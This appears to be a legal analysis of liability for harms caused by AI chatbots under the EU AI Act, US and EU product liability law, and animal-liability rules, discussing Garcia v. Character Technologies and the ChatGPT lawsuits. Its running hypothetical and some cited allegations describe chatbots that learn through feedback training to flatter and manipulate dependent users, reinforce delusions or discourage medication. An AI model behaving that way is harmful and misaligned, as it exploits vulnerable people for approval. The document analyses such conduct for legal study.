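Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if two further conditions hold. First, the techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Second, this must cause significant harm to them or to someone else, or be reasonably likely to.

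The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as also covering systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. On that reading, a company is not exempt just because its system learned to manipulate people by itself. The Commission explains that a system may learn these techniques from training data that contains many examples of them, or because it can "game" human feedback. The provider's good intentions make no difference in one illustration that closely resembles the wellness chatbot, where a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise to excess without rest or water, and someone has a heart attack.

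However, the Commission would not apply the ban where the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It also considers it particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm. On this reading, the ban does not require intent but comes close to requiring negligence. The deployer of the wellness chatbot would have trouble calling the manipulation incidental, because its retraining strengthened the behaviour every week.

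The Commission normally asks how an average member of the affected group would react, but it lets authorities consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. This matters for a chatbot that treats 98% of its users properly. The ban also covers more kinds of loss than negligence does. The Commission counts financial and psychological harm, which could include B's and C's, and D's could qualify as harm to another person. But the harm must be significant, and a short period of distress or the loss of $3,000 may not be enough. The Commission would consider how vulnerable the victims were, how long the harm lasted and how many people it affected.

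A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Emotional dependence is not on that list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. B would be in a similar position only if B had such a disability. The Forum concludes that both bans set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements.

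Although the guidelines are not binding and the ban does not itself give victims a claim for compensation, the guidelines are useful evidence of what a careful company should have known. Since February 2025, any company that trains a chatbot on user feedback has been able to read in an official document that such training can produce manipulation. In some countries, the ban might also support a claim for compensation. Under German law, someone who is at fault in breaching a statute meant to protect others must compensate them, even for purely economic loss. If German courts decided that Article 5 was such a statute, and the sales pitch fell within the ban, B could recover the $3,000 there without any new duty of care.

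## Liability for defective products in the United States and the European Union

A negligence case is largely about what the company knew, what it could have tested and what the tests would have cost. Under product liability, A can leave most of this aside but must prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the hospital stay. The deployer may then have to pay even if it took reasonable care. Product liability therefore lies between negligence and the strict liability of a blasting company, which pays for the damage it causes even if its explosives worked perfectly. How close it is to either depends on what counts as a defect.

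### How American courts recognise a defect

American law distinguishes defects of manufacture, design and warning, and most states recognise strict liability for products, as George Mason University (2026) notes in slides on chatbot claims. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like a hairline crack in one bottle out of thousands. The seller is liable for it even if the seller was careful and nobody could have foreseen the defect. A court would probably treat the wellness chatbot's advice about medication as a design problem. A plaintiff might argue that the chatbot departs from its design, since nobody specified that advice, but manufacturing defects normally affect only some units, and every user of the chatbot talks to the same model, which does what its training made it do.

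Courts judge designs by two main tests. Under the risk-utility test, they compare the danger of a design with its usefulness and with the cost of making it safer. The Restatement's 1998 volume on products requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This requirement is easier to meet for a retrained chatbot than for many machines, because the earlier version already existed and A doesn't have to invent a safer one. A could also propose the same chatbot trained without conversations about medication.

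The calculation resembles the Hand formula, but courts may make it with hindsight. Suppose again that leaving out the medication conversations costs $300,000 a year in lost quality and prevents one injury worth $1 million. If a reasonable company would have foreseen only a 10% chance that the chatbot would learn this behaviour, the expected saving was $100,000, less than the cost, and keeping the conversations was not careless. The deployer could make the same argument under the Restatement, which refers to foreseeable risks. In California, however, the state's Supreme Court allowed juries to judge a design with hindsight in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A jury could then count the full $1 million and find the chatbot defective even though the company had been careful. Once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the defendant must also prove that the design's benefits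 outweighed its risks.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. California lets claimants use either test. Florida's Supreme Court preferred consumer expectations in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to make a safer alternative design a condition of liability.

This test suits A, since the chatbot's advice clearly falls short of what people expect from a wellness app. The deployer could object that California reserves the test for products that jurors have everyday experience with, and that nobody has everyday experience of training a language model on ratings. But jurors only need to judge the chatbot's advice, not how it was trained, just as they can tell that a parked car shouldn't catch fire without understanding its engine. A more troubling problem is that consumers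 expect less safety as a danger becomes well known. If newspapers report often enough that chatbots flatter people, ordinary consumers may come to expect it, and the test would then treat the same flattering chatbot as less defective.

A seller can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk. In California, this covers risks that were known or could have been known from the best scientific knowledge of the time, even if the particular seller was unaware of them. The general risk of learned manipulation has met that standard since the 2024 experiments on training with user feedback. A warning might not have helped A, however, because people who feel that a chatbot is their only friend may not be put off by a notice that it could exploit their loneliness.

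### *Garcia* and the question of what a product is

These tests apply only if the chatbot is a product. American courts have traditionally distinguished a tangible object from the ideas it carries, so a book is a defective product if its cover is poisonous but not if its opinions are harmful. The most detailed treatment of whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

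Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, mainly through talking to chatbots that played *Game of Thrones* characters, and he killed himself in February 2024 moments after a last exchange with one of them. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before it heard any evidence. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's account is true, so the order of 21 May 2025 decided only which claims could proceed. The court did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

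The court reviewed earlier cases. Courts had refused to treat the ideas in a video game or a role-playing book as products, but a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver alleged that its design distracted the driver. Courts were divided on whether social media platforms were products. The judge concluded that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also about the lack of age checks and ways to report problems, and about characters with human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such design choices.

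That reasoning favors plaintiffs, since almost any harmful conversation is possible only because of some design choice. Learned manipulation will test it, because the weekly retraining of the wellness chatbot causes harm entirely through words, whereas a missing age check can be described without mentioning any message. The deployer would argue that A is really complaining about an idea, that A could do without the tablets. A would reply that the defect is a training procedure that rewards whatever pleases dependent users, and that the idea is merely what the procedure happened to produce. A's argument is better, because the older cases protect authors who chose to express something, and no author chose to express this idea.

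A company that never intended the manipulation escapes a claim for deceit, but its lack of intent also makes it harder to defend the manipulation as its own free speech. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' messages because users have a right to receive them. The court was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. It relied on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether constitutional protection might be different for a system that shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". That description also fits a chatbot retrained on thumbs-up ratings.

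Google remained in the case as an alleged component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Inventing similar technology would not have been enough, but Garcia alleged that Google contributed its own technology and the computing infrastructure that Character.AI needed. In the wellness chatbot case, the developer clearly supplied a component. If it took no part in the weekly retraining, A would have to prove that the model was already defective when the deployer received it, perhaps because 1% of its replies to dependent users encouraged them to skip their tablets. Few juries would consider a 1% failure rate in a general-purpose model a defect, unless the developer knew how the deployer planned to train it.

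The order also allowed Garcia's negligence claim to proceed. Florida imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", and the court thought the release of Character.AI created such a risk because Google employees had allegedly warned about such models. This describes the risk almost as broadly as possible. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could consider the narrower questions of breach and causation, so no appeal court reviewed the order. Other judges may follow the order, but it doesn't bind them.

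### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose suicide was mentioned earlier, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* makes two claims about ChatGPT's design, one in strict liability and one in negligence, and the same two about missing warnings. The parents rely on the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says that it directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reported. Even if that is accurate, it would not rule out a defect, because a defective product can behave safely a hundred times before it fails.

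More suits followed in November 2025. In one, described in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin after its upgrade to GPT-4o. In February 2026 a judge brought together the California cases, which by then numbered twelve, under the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, Order Re* (2026). According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion for coordination discussed eight cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48.

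The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about methods of self-harm. The first two allegations could describe learned manipulation, if the plaintiffs can show that training on users' approval produced the behaviour. The third is different because a model that answers a dangerous question may simply be too compliant, and the remedy would be better refusals.

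Two further cases come from the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case was over. That decision was procedural and had no bearing on whether ChatGPT is defective. Adams's position is similar to D's, because the claim over her death is that she was harmed by what a chatbot told another person.

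Public authorities have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so on 1 June 2026, when more than 20 suits against the company were already pending (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. This allegation about purpose goes further than saying that a model learned bad behavior in training, but the states may not need to prove it. If OpenAI knew of the behavior and advertised ChatGPT as safe, the advertising was misleading however the behavior arose.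 The charge also does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Plaintiffs filed four more private suits in San Francisco the same week. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

OpenAI argues that product liability does not apply to ChatGPT because it is not a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company made this argument, among others, in asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. No court appears to have ruled on that argument yet. The closest trial verdict is against social media companies. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes. Because the jury found negligence, its verdict does not settle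 whether such features are products.

### When the defendant runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company cited high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt. The bankruptcy therefore cannot be attributed to lawsuits alone.

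According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is trying to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", and a court hearing on the sale is set for 3 and 4 December. The buyer in such a sale usually gets the technology without the old debts, and people with claims against the company have to share the proceeds with its other creditors. Disney's opening bid for some of the assets is $20 million. If the sale raised no more than that and all creditors were paid at the same rate, they would get less than 40 cents for each dollar owed, before deducting the costs of the bankruptcy.

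Strict liability can't protect victims from a defendant that is unable to pay. If the wellness chatbot's deployer is a small firm with one product, A may collect little of a large judgment, and A's best hope is to hold the developer liable as well.

### Two attempts at legislation

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must maintain a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts and must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. People injured by a violation can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. The wellness chatbot may well meet this definition, but these duties do not prohibit talking an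 adult out of medication or into a coaching plan. An early version of the bill came much closer to addressing the cause of learned manipulation by requiring operators to take steps against reward patterns that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement.

The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as a developer would be, and weekly retraining looks like a substantial modification. As introduced, the bill also defined harm to include financial injury and emotional distress, which could give B and C claims that existing product law denies them. For design defects, however, it kept the emphasis on foreseeable risks and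 a reasonable alternative design, so companies could still argue about how much they should have foreseen. A New Jersey bill would also treat chatbots as products, according to the title of EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

### Software that keeps learning under the EU directive

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classifies software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It covers free apps if a company supplies them commercially. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude or limit this liability.

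A version of the American distinction survives, because recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. (Recitals explain a directive's purpose and guide its interpretation, but only the articles are binding.) In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the previous directive to an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from the column, though the deployer might compare them, because a chatbot's main function is to generate replies, whereas the horseradish advice had nothing to do with how the newspaper worked as an object. Recital 13 also lists AI systems as products, which would make little sense if everything they wrote were exempt.

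A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than what the victim expected or what people have grown used to. A danger is therefore not acceptable merely because it is well known. For the same reason, a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by warning of every conceivable side effect.

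Article 7 requires courts to consider, among other circumstances, a product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. Lonely people are an obvious audience for a wellness chatbot, so their dependence on it is hardly an unforeseeable misuse. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer whose design gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should "remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

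Read literally, the recital removes the question of foresight almost entirely. The deployer could not defend itself by saying that nobody expected the medication advice, because the recital covers unexpected behaviour. Article 7 itself, however, makes learning only one factor among several. A court that followed the article closely might still find that a chatbot that gives one odd reply in a million is as safe as people are entitled to expect, but it could hardly find the same of a chatbot that gives harmful advice in 30% of its conversations with dependent users.

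### Control after release

The previous directive dated from 1985, when manufacturers usually had no further contact with their products after selling them. It let a manufacturer escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The new directive largely withdraws this defence for software that remains under the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer can update. The deployer retrains the wellness chatbot every week, so it can't plead that the chatbot was harmless at launch.

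The developer's position is less clear. A developer also counts as having control if it authorises or consents to someone else's modification of its product. A licence that expressly permits retraining on user ratings looks like consent, but making retraining technically possible is not enough. The developer also has a separate defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. It would argue that the weekly retraining was the deployer's design. A would then have to show that the model was a defective component before any retraining, much as in an American court. If A succeeded, each company could be liable for the whole loss, so A could still recover from the developer if the deployer went bankrupt. If no liable party can pay, member states may set up compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money.

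Control also affects which directive applies. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. A chatbot launched earlier falls under the old rules unless it is later substantially modified. The modified chatbot then counts as newly supplied on the date of the change, even if the change resulted from continuous learning.

Where safety legislation sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also increases or alters the hazard. This definition is hard to apply to weekly retraining, because each update might look minor although together they turn a cautious chatbot into a dangerous one. In the earlier worked example, the share of encouraging replies rises from 1% to 53% in eight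 weeks, but never by more than 15 percentage points in a single week. A deployer that had written in its risk assessment that the chatbot might learn such behaviour could argue that no substantial modification took place, but it would then be admitting that it had known of the danger.

### Discoverable by whom?

Foresight matters again under the development risk defence, which requires a producer to show that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company actually knew. The test is therefore whether anyone with access to that knowledge could have discovered the manipulation, and it is the same for OpenAI as for a small deployer that has never heard of the research on user feedback.

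Knowledge must still be accessible. When the Court of Justice considered the old defence in 1997, its Advocate General gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in a local journal in Chinese, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. Research on learned manipulation is in English and free to read online. A company's unpublished internal test results are more like the Manchurian journal. If only the developer knew from such tests that its model readily learned to exploit lonely users, the deployer could argue that this knowledge was not accessible.

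Under the old directive, courts considered the state of scientific knowledge when the product entered circulation. Article 11 now refers to that moment "or" to the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. A defendant could read the "or" as a choice and rely on what science could discover at launch. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading that the defect must have remained undiscoverable throughout. On that reading, a deployer that continues to update its chatbot has to keep up with the research.

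The defence is also narrower than an argument that the company took reasonable care, because the cost of discovering the defect is irrelevant. Suppose the deployer could have found the behaviour only by spending $5 million on tests that would have prevented $1.2 million of harm. Skipping the tests was reasonable under the Hand formula, but the deployer still has to compensate A under the directive because the defect was discoverable.

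Courts have also considered how specifically the defect must have been discoverable. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case on the old defence, patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence covers only unknown risks. Once the suppliers knew of the risk in blood generally, they could not rely on being unable to detect the virus in a particular bag. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995 over an exploding bottle of mineral water.

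If courts applied this reasoning to chatbots, no company that trains on users' approval could use the defence, because published research already describes the general risk that such systems learn to exploit people. The deployer would object that the blood suppliers knew which disease to fear, while the deployer knew only of a broad tendency that might take many forms. The objection has some force, because "a chatbot may learn to exploit vulnerable people" is a much looser description than "blood may carry this virus", and the more loosely a known risk can be described, the fewer defects the defence covers.

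This disagreement does not affect the outcome of the wellness chatbot case. Even if the deployer only had to show that the specific strategy was undiscoverable, it would fail, because nine conversations with a tester playing a dependent user would have revealed the strategy, and the method for such tests is public. The disagreement would decide a harder case, in which advice causes harm slowly and no available grader recognises it as harmful. The deployer would win that case if the court asked whether the specific defect was discoverable, and lose if it asked whether the general risk was.

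Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. They may also exclude it for particular types of product if this is proportionate and serves a public interest. A national parliament could therefore hold makers of companion chatbots liable for unknown risks.

### Help with the evidence

Under the directive, once A has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can also order the deployer to disclose the evidence it holds and, if necessary, to compile it into an intelligible form. This would mean the ratings, the training records and any test results. If the deployer refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.

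The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. As under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine, clear advice to stop the tablets would help A more than vague encouragement. The court must likewise presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A could try to rely on the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, though the deployer would argue that the ban is not a product safety requirement.

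If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely. The European Parliament and Council cite machine learning as a source of such complexity, and they do not require the claimant to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make proof difficult.

Under the most useful presumption, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the chatbot is defective and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Going to hospital after stopping medication is an expected result of a chatbot encouraging people to stop, so A would not need group statistics to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the injury. The deployer may rebut any of these presumptions, for example with messages showing that A had stopped taking the tablets before the subject came up.

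### The four injured people

A has a good claim in both systems, at least against the deployer, provided that an American court accepts the chatbot as a product. A's own fault may reduce the damages in either system. Users do better here than under the Restatement's rules for animals and dangerous activities, because product liability, which was designed largely for customers, does not exclude people who sought a benefit.

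D can also claim. American strict liability has long extended to bystanders, and the court in *Garcia* cited a 1976 Florida decision that applied it to foreseeable ones. Other road users are foreseeable if the chatbot affects how people use medicines they need to drive safely. The EU directive protects any natural person, and D could recover for physical injuries and, unless D used the car exclusively for work, for damage to the car. A's driving also contributed to the crash, but A is a third party, so this doesn't reduce the deployer's liability. D must still prove that the chatbot's defect was a cause of the crash. The presumption of causation is weaker for D than for A, because a car crash is a less typical result of bad medical advice than A's illness is.

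B has no product liability claim in either system for the $3,000 spent on useless coaching, because the loss is purely economic. Recital 24 of the EU directive expressly excludes such losses. B would have to rely on contract or consumer law. If the chatbot had instead persuaded B to buy a $3,000 exercise machine that collapsed and broke B's arm, B would have a product liability claim for the injury.

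C's undiagnosed distress does not support a claim under the directive. Recital 21 refers to damage that is medically certified, affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. If C were diagnosed with an anxiety disorder and could link it to the chatbot, C would have a claim much like A's. American law is less clear-cut, but strict product liability rarely covers emotional distress without physical injury.

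### A directive without a partner

The directive does not itself give A a claim against the deployer. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. In a country that misses the deadline, A could not rely on the directive against the deployer, because directives don't create obligations between private parties. National judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and A might have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

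The European Commission had meant the directive to work alongside the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's proven carelessness had caused a harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

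In October 2026, members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

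Neither side's argument quite matches what the rules leave uncovered. The new product rules already treat a chatbot that causes someone to be hospitalised much like a charger that causes a house fire. The AI Act can lead to fines, but it does not compensate victims. The remaining problems are harm that occurs before a system reaches the market, which van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover, and financial losses such as B's. The old proposal would have helped B only in part. It would have made it easier to connect carelessness to the harm, but left each country to decide whether lost money counts as damage.

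## What the law on animals requires a keeper to foresee

Under product liability, a claimant must show that the product was defective. A tiger can maul someone without being defective, so judges developed separate rules for animals, which some lawyers now want to extend to AI. In English and American law, a keeper who took every reasonable care may still have to pay, but only if people already recognised the danger, either from long experience of the species or from that animal's past behaviour.

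### Wild animals

In *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), the English Court of Appeal held the owner of a performing elephant liable for its attack on a man at a show, although the elephant was trained and had never hurt anyone before. Lord Esher divided animals into two classes, in a passage that the Alberta Court of Queen's Bench quoted in *Lewis v. Oeming* (1983). Sheep, horses, dogs and some other kinds have proved harmless over generations, and their owners are liable only if they knew that the particular animal was dangerous. Anyone who keeps another kind of animal must prevent it from injuring people, whether or not he knows it is dangerous.

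The classification depends on a species' place in human life, not on one animal's temper. In *McQuaker v. Goddard*, an English case reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a zoo camel bit a visitor. The judges classed camels as domestic, and the visitor lost. In Upper Burma, where elephants were working animals, a colonial court declined to follow *Filburn* and required the claimant to prove negligence. The American test similarly depends on whether custom recognises the class of animal as "devoted to the service of mankind", according to a commentary quoted by the Washington Court of Appeals.

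The leading English case on the extent of this liability is the Queen's Bench Division's *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957). A married couple had a booth at the circus's funfair. Someone brought in a dog, against the rules, and it alarmed the passing elephants, which knocked the booth down and badly injured the wife. Mr Justice Devlin accepted that the elephant responsible was tame and in practice no more dangerous than a cow. He still held the circus liable, as if it had let a wild elephant loose, and ruled that it was no defence that somebody else had brought the dog.

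The elephant had acted out of fright rather than savagery, but Devlin considered this irrelevant. If someone wakes to find an escaped tiger on the bed and has a heart attack, he said, it doesn't matter that "the intentions of the tiger were quite amiable". He thought it might be unreasonable to hold the owner of a biting dog responsible for everything the dog did afterwards, but also unreasonable to limit the liability for a tiger. Even so, according to Casebriefs, a study aid for law students, a circus would not have been liable under the common law of the time if an elephant had merely slipped.

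The American rule, stated in section 22 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, is that the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm the animal causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury.

The individual animal's character does not matter under this test. Hector, the tiger in *Lewis v. Oeming*, came to an Alberta game farm as a 15-pound kitten. Staff bottle-fed him, he shared his enclosure with a Labrador, and he had never attacked anyone. He had grown to 400 pounds when an employee opened the gate late one evening to fetch a baseball cap, and Hector fractured the employee's skull. The farm's lawyer accepted that a hand-reared tiger is inherently dangerous and that the owner would have been strictly liable if Hector had escaped. But he argued that Hector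 had not escaped, and that the employee had no permission to open the enclosure.

Section 22 therefore makes foreseeability part of the definition of a wild animal rather than a test of the particular attack. A court has only to decide whether unrestrained tigers are likely to injure people, so nobody has to predict that Hector will attack or what will provoke him. The keeper can't challenge that decision with evidence of Hector's good behaviour.

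The category also affects which injuries count. Under the previous Restatement (1977), the harm must result from a dangerous tendency that is typical of that class of wild animal or that the keeper knew or had reason to know of. If someone trips over a sleeping tiger in the dark, the injury probably doesn't count, because the fall has little to do with what makes tigers dangerous.

### Domestic animals in American law

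Section 23 of the Restatement makes the owner or possessor of a dog or a horse strictly liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the particular animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category. The harm must also result from those tendencies.

This is called the "one bite" rule because a dog's first bite shows the owner that it tends to bite. The name is misleading, because a dog that lunges at every visitor can show the same tendency without biting anyone.

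For an owner to be strictly liable for harm their dog causes, they must have known that it was prone to the kind of behaviour that caused the harm, but they need not have foreseen the occasion or the victim. Suppose an owner knows that their dog has bitten two postmen. If it bites a third, the owner is strictly liable. If it runs playfully under a bicycle instead, the owner is not strictly liable, because the habit of biting did not cause the crash. The cyclist would have to prove negligence, for example that the owner let the dog off its lead beside a busy cycle path.

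Under the Restatement, a person has "reason to know" a fact if they have information from which a reasonable person would infer it. This standard imposes no duty to investigate. An owner who has seen no warning signs therefore escapes strict liability even if a simple test would have revealed the danger, though failing to test might be negligent. Some courts require actual knowledge of the propensity, as Illinois common law does according to the Illinois Courts' jury instructions. Illinois has since broadened liability by statute for animals that attack peaceable people without provocation.

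The tendency must also be abnormal, which depends heavily on the group of animals a court uses for comparison. Butting people is unusual for sheep in general but not for rams. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (Washington Court of Appeals, 2015), a man attacked by a ram relied on a comment to section 23 suggesting that courts might one day consider "particular genders" of a species. The court kept the traditional rule, under which bulls, stallions and rams do not count as abnormally dangerous.

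Someone injured by a ram can still have a remedy, because the owner must take reasonable care, and the care required depends on the animal's character. An owner who knows of an ordinary danger is therefore liable only if careless, while an owner who knows of an abnormal danger is liable whatever precautions they took.

### The Animals Act, condition by condition

The *Animals Act 1971* replaced the common law on dangerous animals in England and Wales. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had proposed keeping strict liability for dangerous species and for individual animals that their keepers knew to be dangerous. It reasoned that knowingly keeping a savage Alsatian creates as great a special risk as keeping a tiger. Such a dog is a hidden danger to its victim, "a wolf in sheep's clothing", as Lord Justice Lewison recalled in the Court of Appeal case *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012).

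Section 2(1) makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species liable for any damage it causes. The only defences concern the victim's own conduct. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. Elephants can qualify because of their size, even if they seldom attack.

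For every other species, section 2(2) sets three conditions, and the claimant must satisfy all of them:

- (a) The damage is of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
- (b) That likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
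- (c) The keeper knew of those characteristics. The knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal also counts, as does that of a child under 16 in the keeper's household who is also a keeper.

In condition (a), "likely" means reasonably to be expected, which is a lower standard than probable. Describing the damage is harder. Nadine Turnbull, an experienced rider, fell from a horse when it would not slow down. Her own expert agreed that hundreds of riders fall off every day and that few are severely injured. Lord Justice Maurice Kay thought this evidence too weak to overturn the usual view that severe injury is to be expected from such a fall.

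Lewison disagreed. Severe injury is likely if a rearing horse throws its rider onto a hard surface and lands on top of her, but it may not be likely if someone simply falls off a horse. A judge who starts from the actual accident will almost always find that severe injury was likely. Lord Justice Stanley Burnton agreed with Lewison on this condition, so two of the three judges would have let the trial judge rely on the expert. The High Court held in *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022) that courts must judge the likelihood without hindsight. That prevents a judge from inferring the risk from the injury, but it doesn't settle how much detail the description of the accident should include.

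### The horses in *Mirvahedy v Henley*

Condition (b) divided the House of Lords in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). In August 1996, something that was never identified terrified the Henleys' horse and two others. They broke through an electric fence and a wooden one and fled for more than a mile. The Henleys' horse ran across a dual carriageway and crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car, seriously injuring him.

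The trial judge found that the Henleys had fenced the field properly, so they were not negligent. Their horse was not abnormal, since any horse will bolt if it is frightened enough, but horses are not normally in a panic. The Lords had to decide whether behaviour that is normal for a species only in particular circumstances satisfies condition (b).

The National Archives' *Bodey v Hall* records that earlier cases had produced two readings, which the Lords named after *Cummings v Granger* (1977) and *Breeden v Lampard* (1985). *Cummings* concerned an Alsatian that attacked someone while guarding a scrapyard. On the *Cummings* reading, aggression that Alsatians normally show only when guarding territory satisfies the condition. On the *Breeden* reading, the animal must be abnormal, and the words about particular circumstances only prevent the owner of a dog that bites everybody from arguing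 that any normal dog might bite while protecting its puppies.

Lords Nicholls, Hobhouse and Walker adopted the *Cummings* reading and held the Henleys liable. Lord Hobhouse reasoned that section 2(2) starts from the assumption that domestic animals are not normally dangerous. That assumption can be wrong because an individual animal differs from its species, or because special circumstances make an ordinary animal dangerous, such as a horse in a blind panic. The wording of the section covers both cases.

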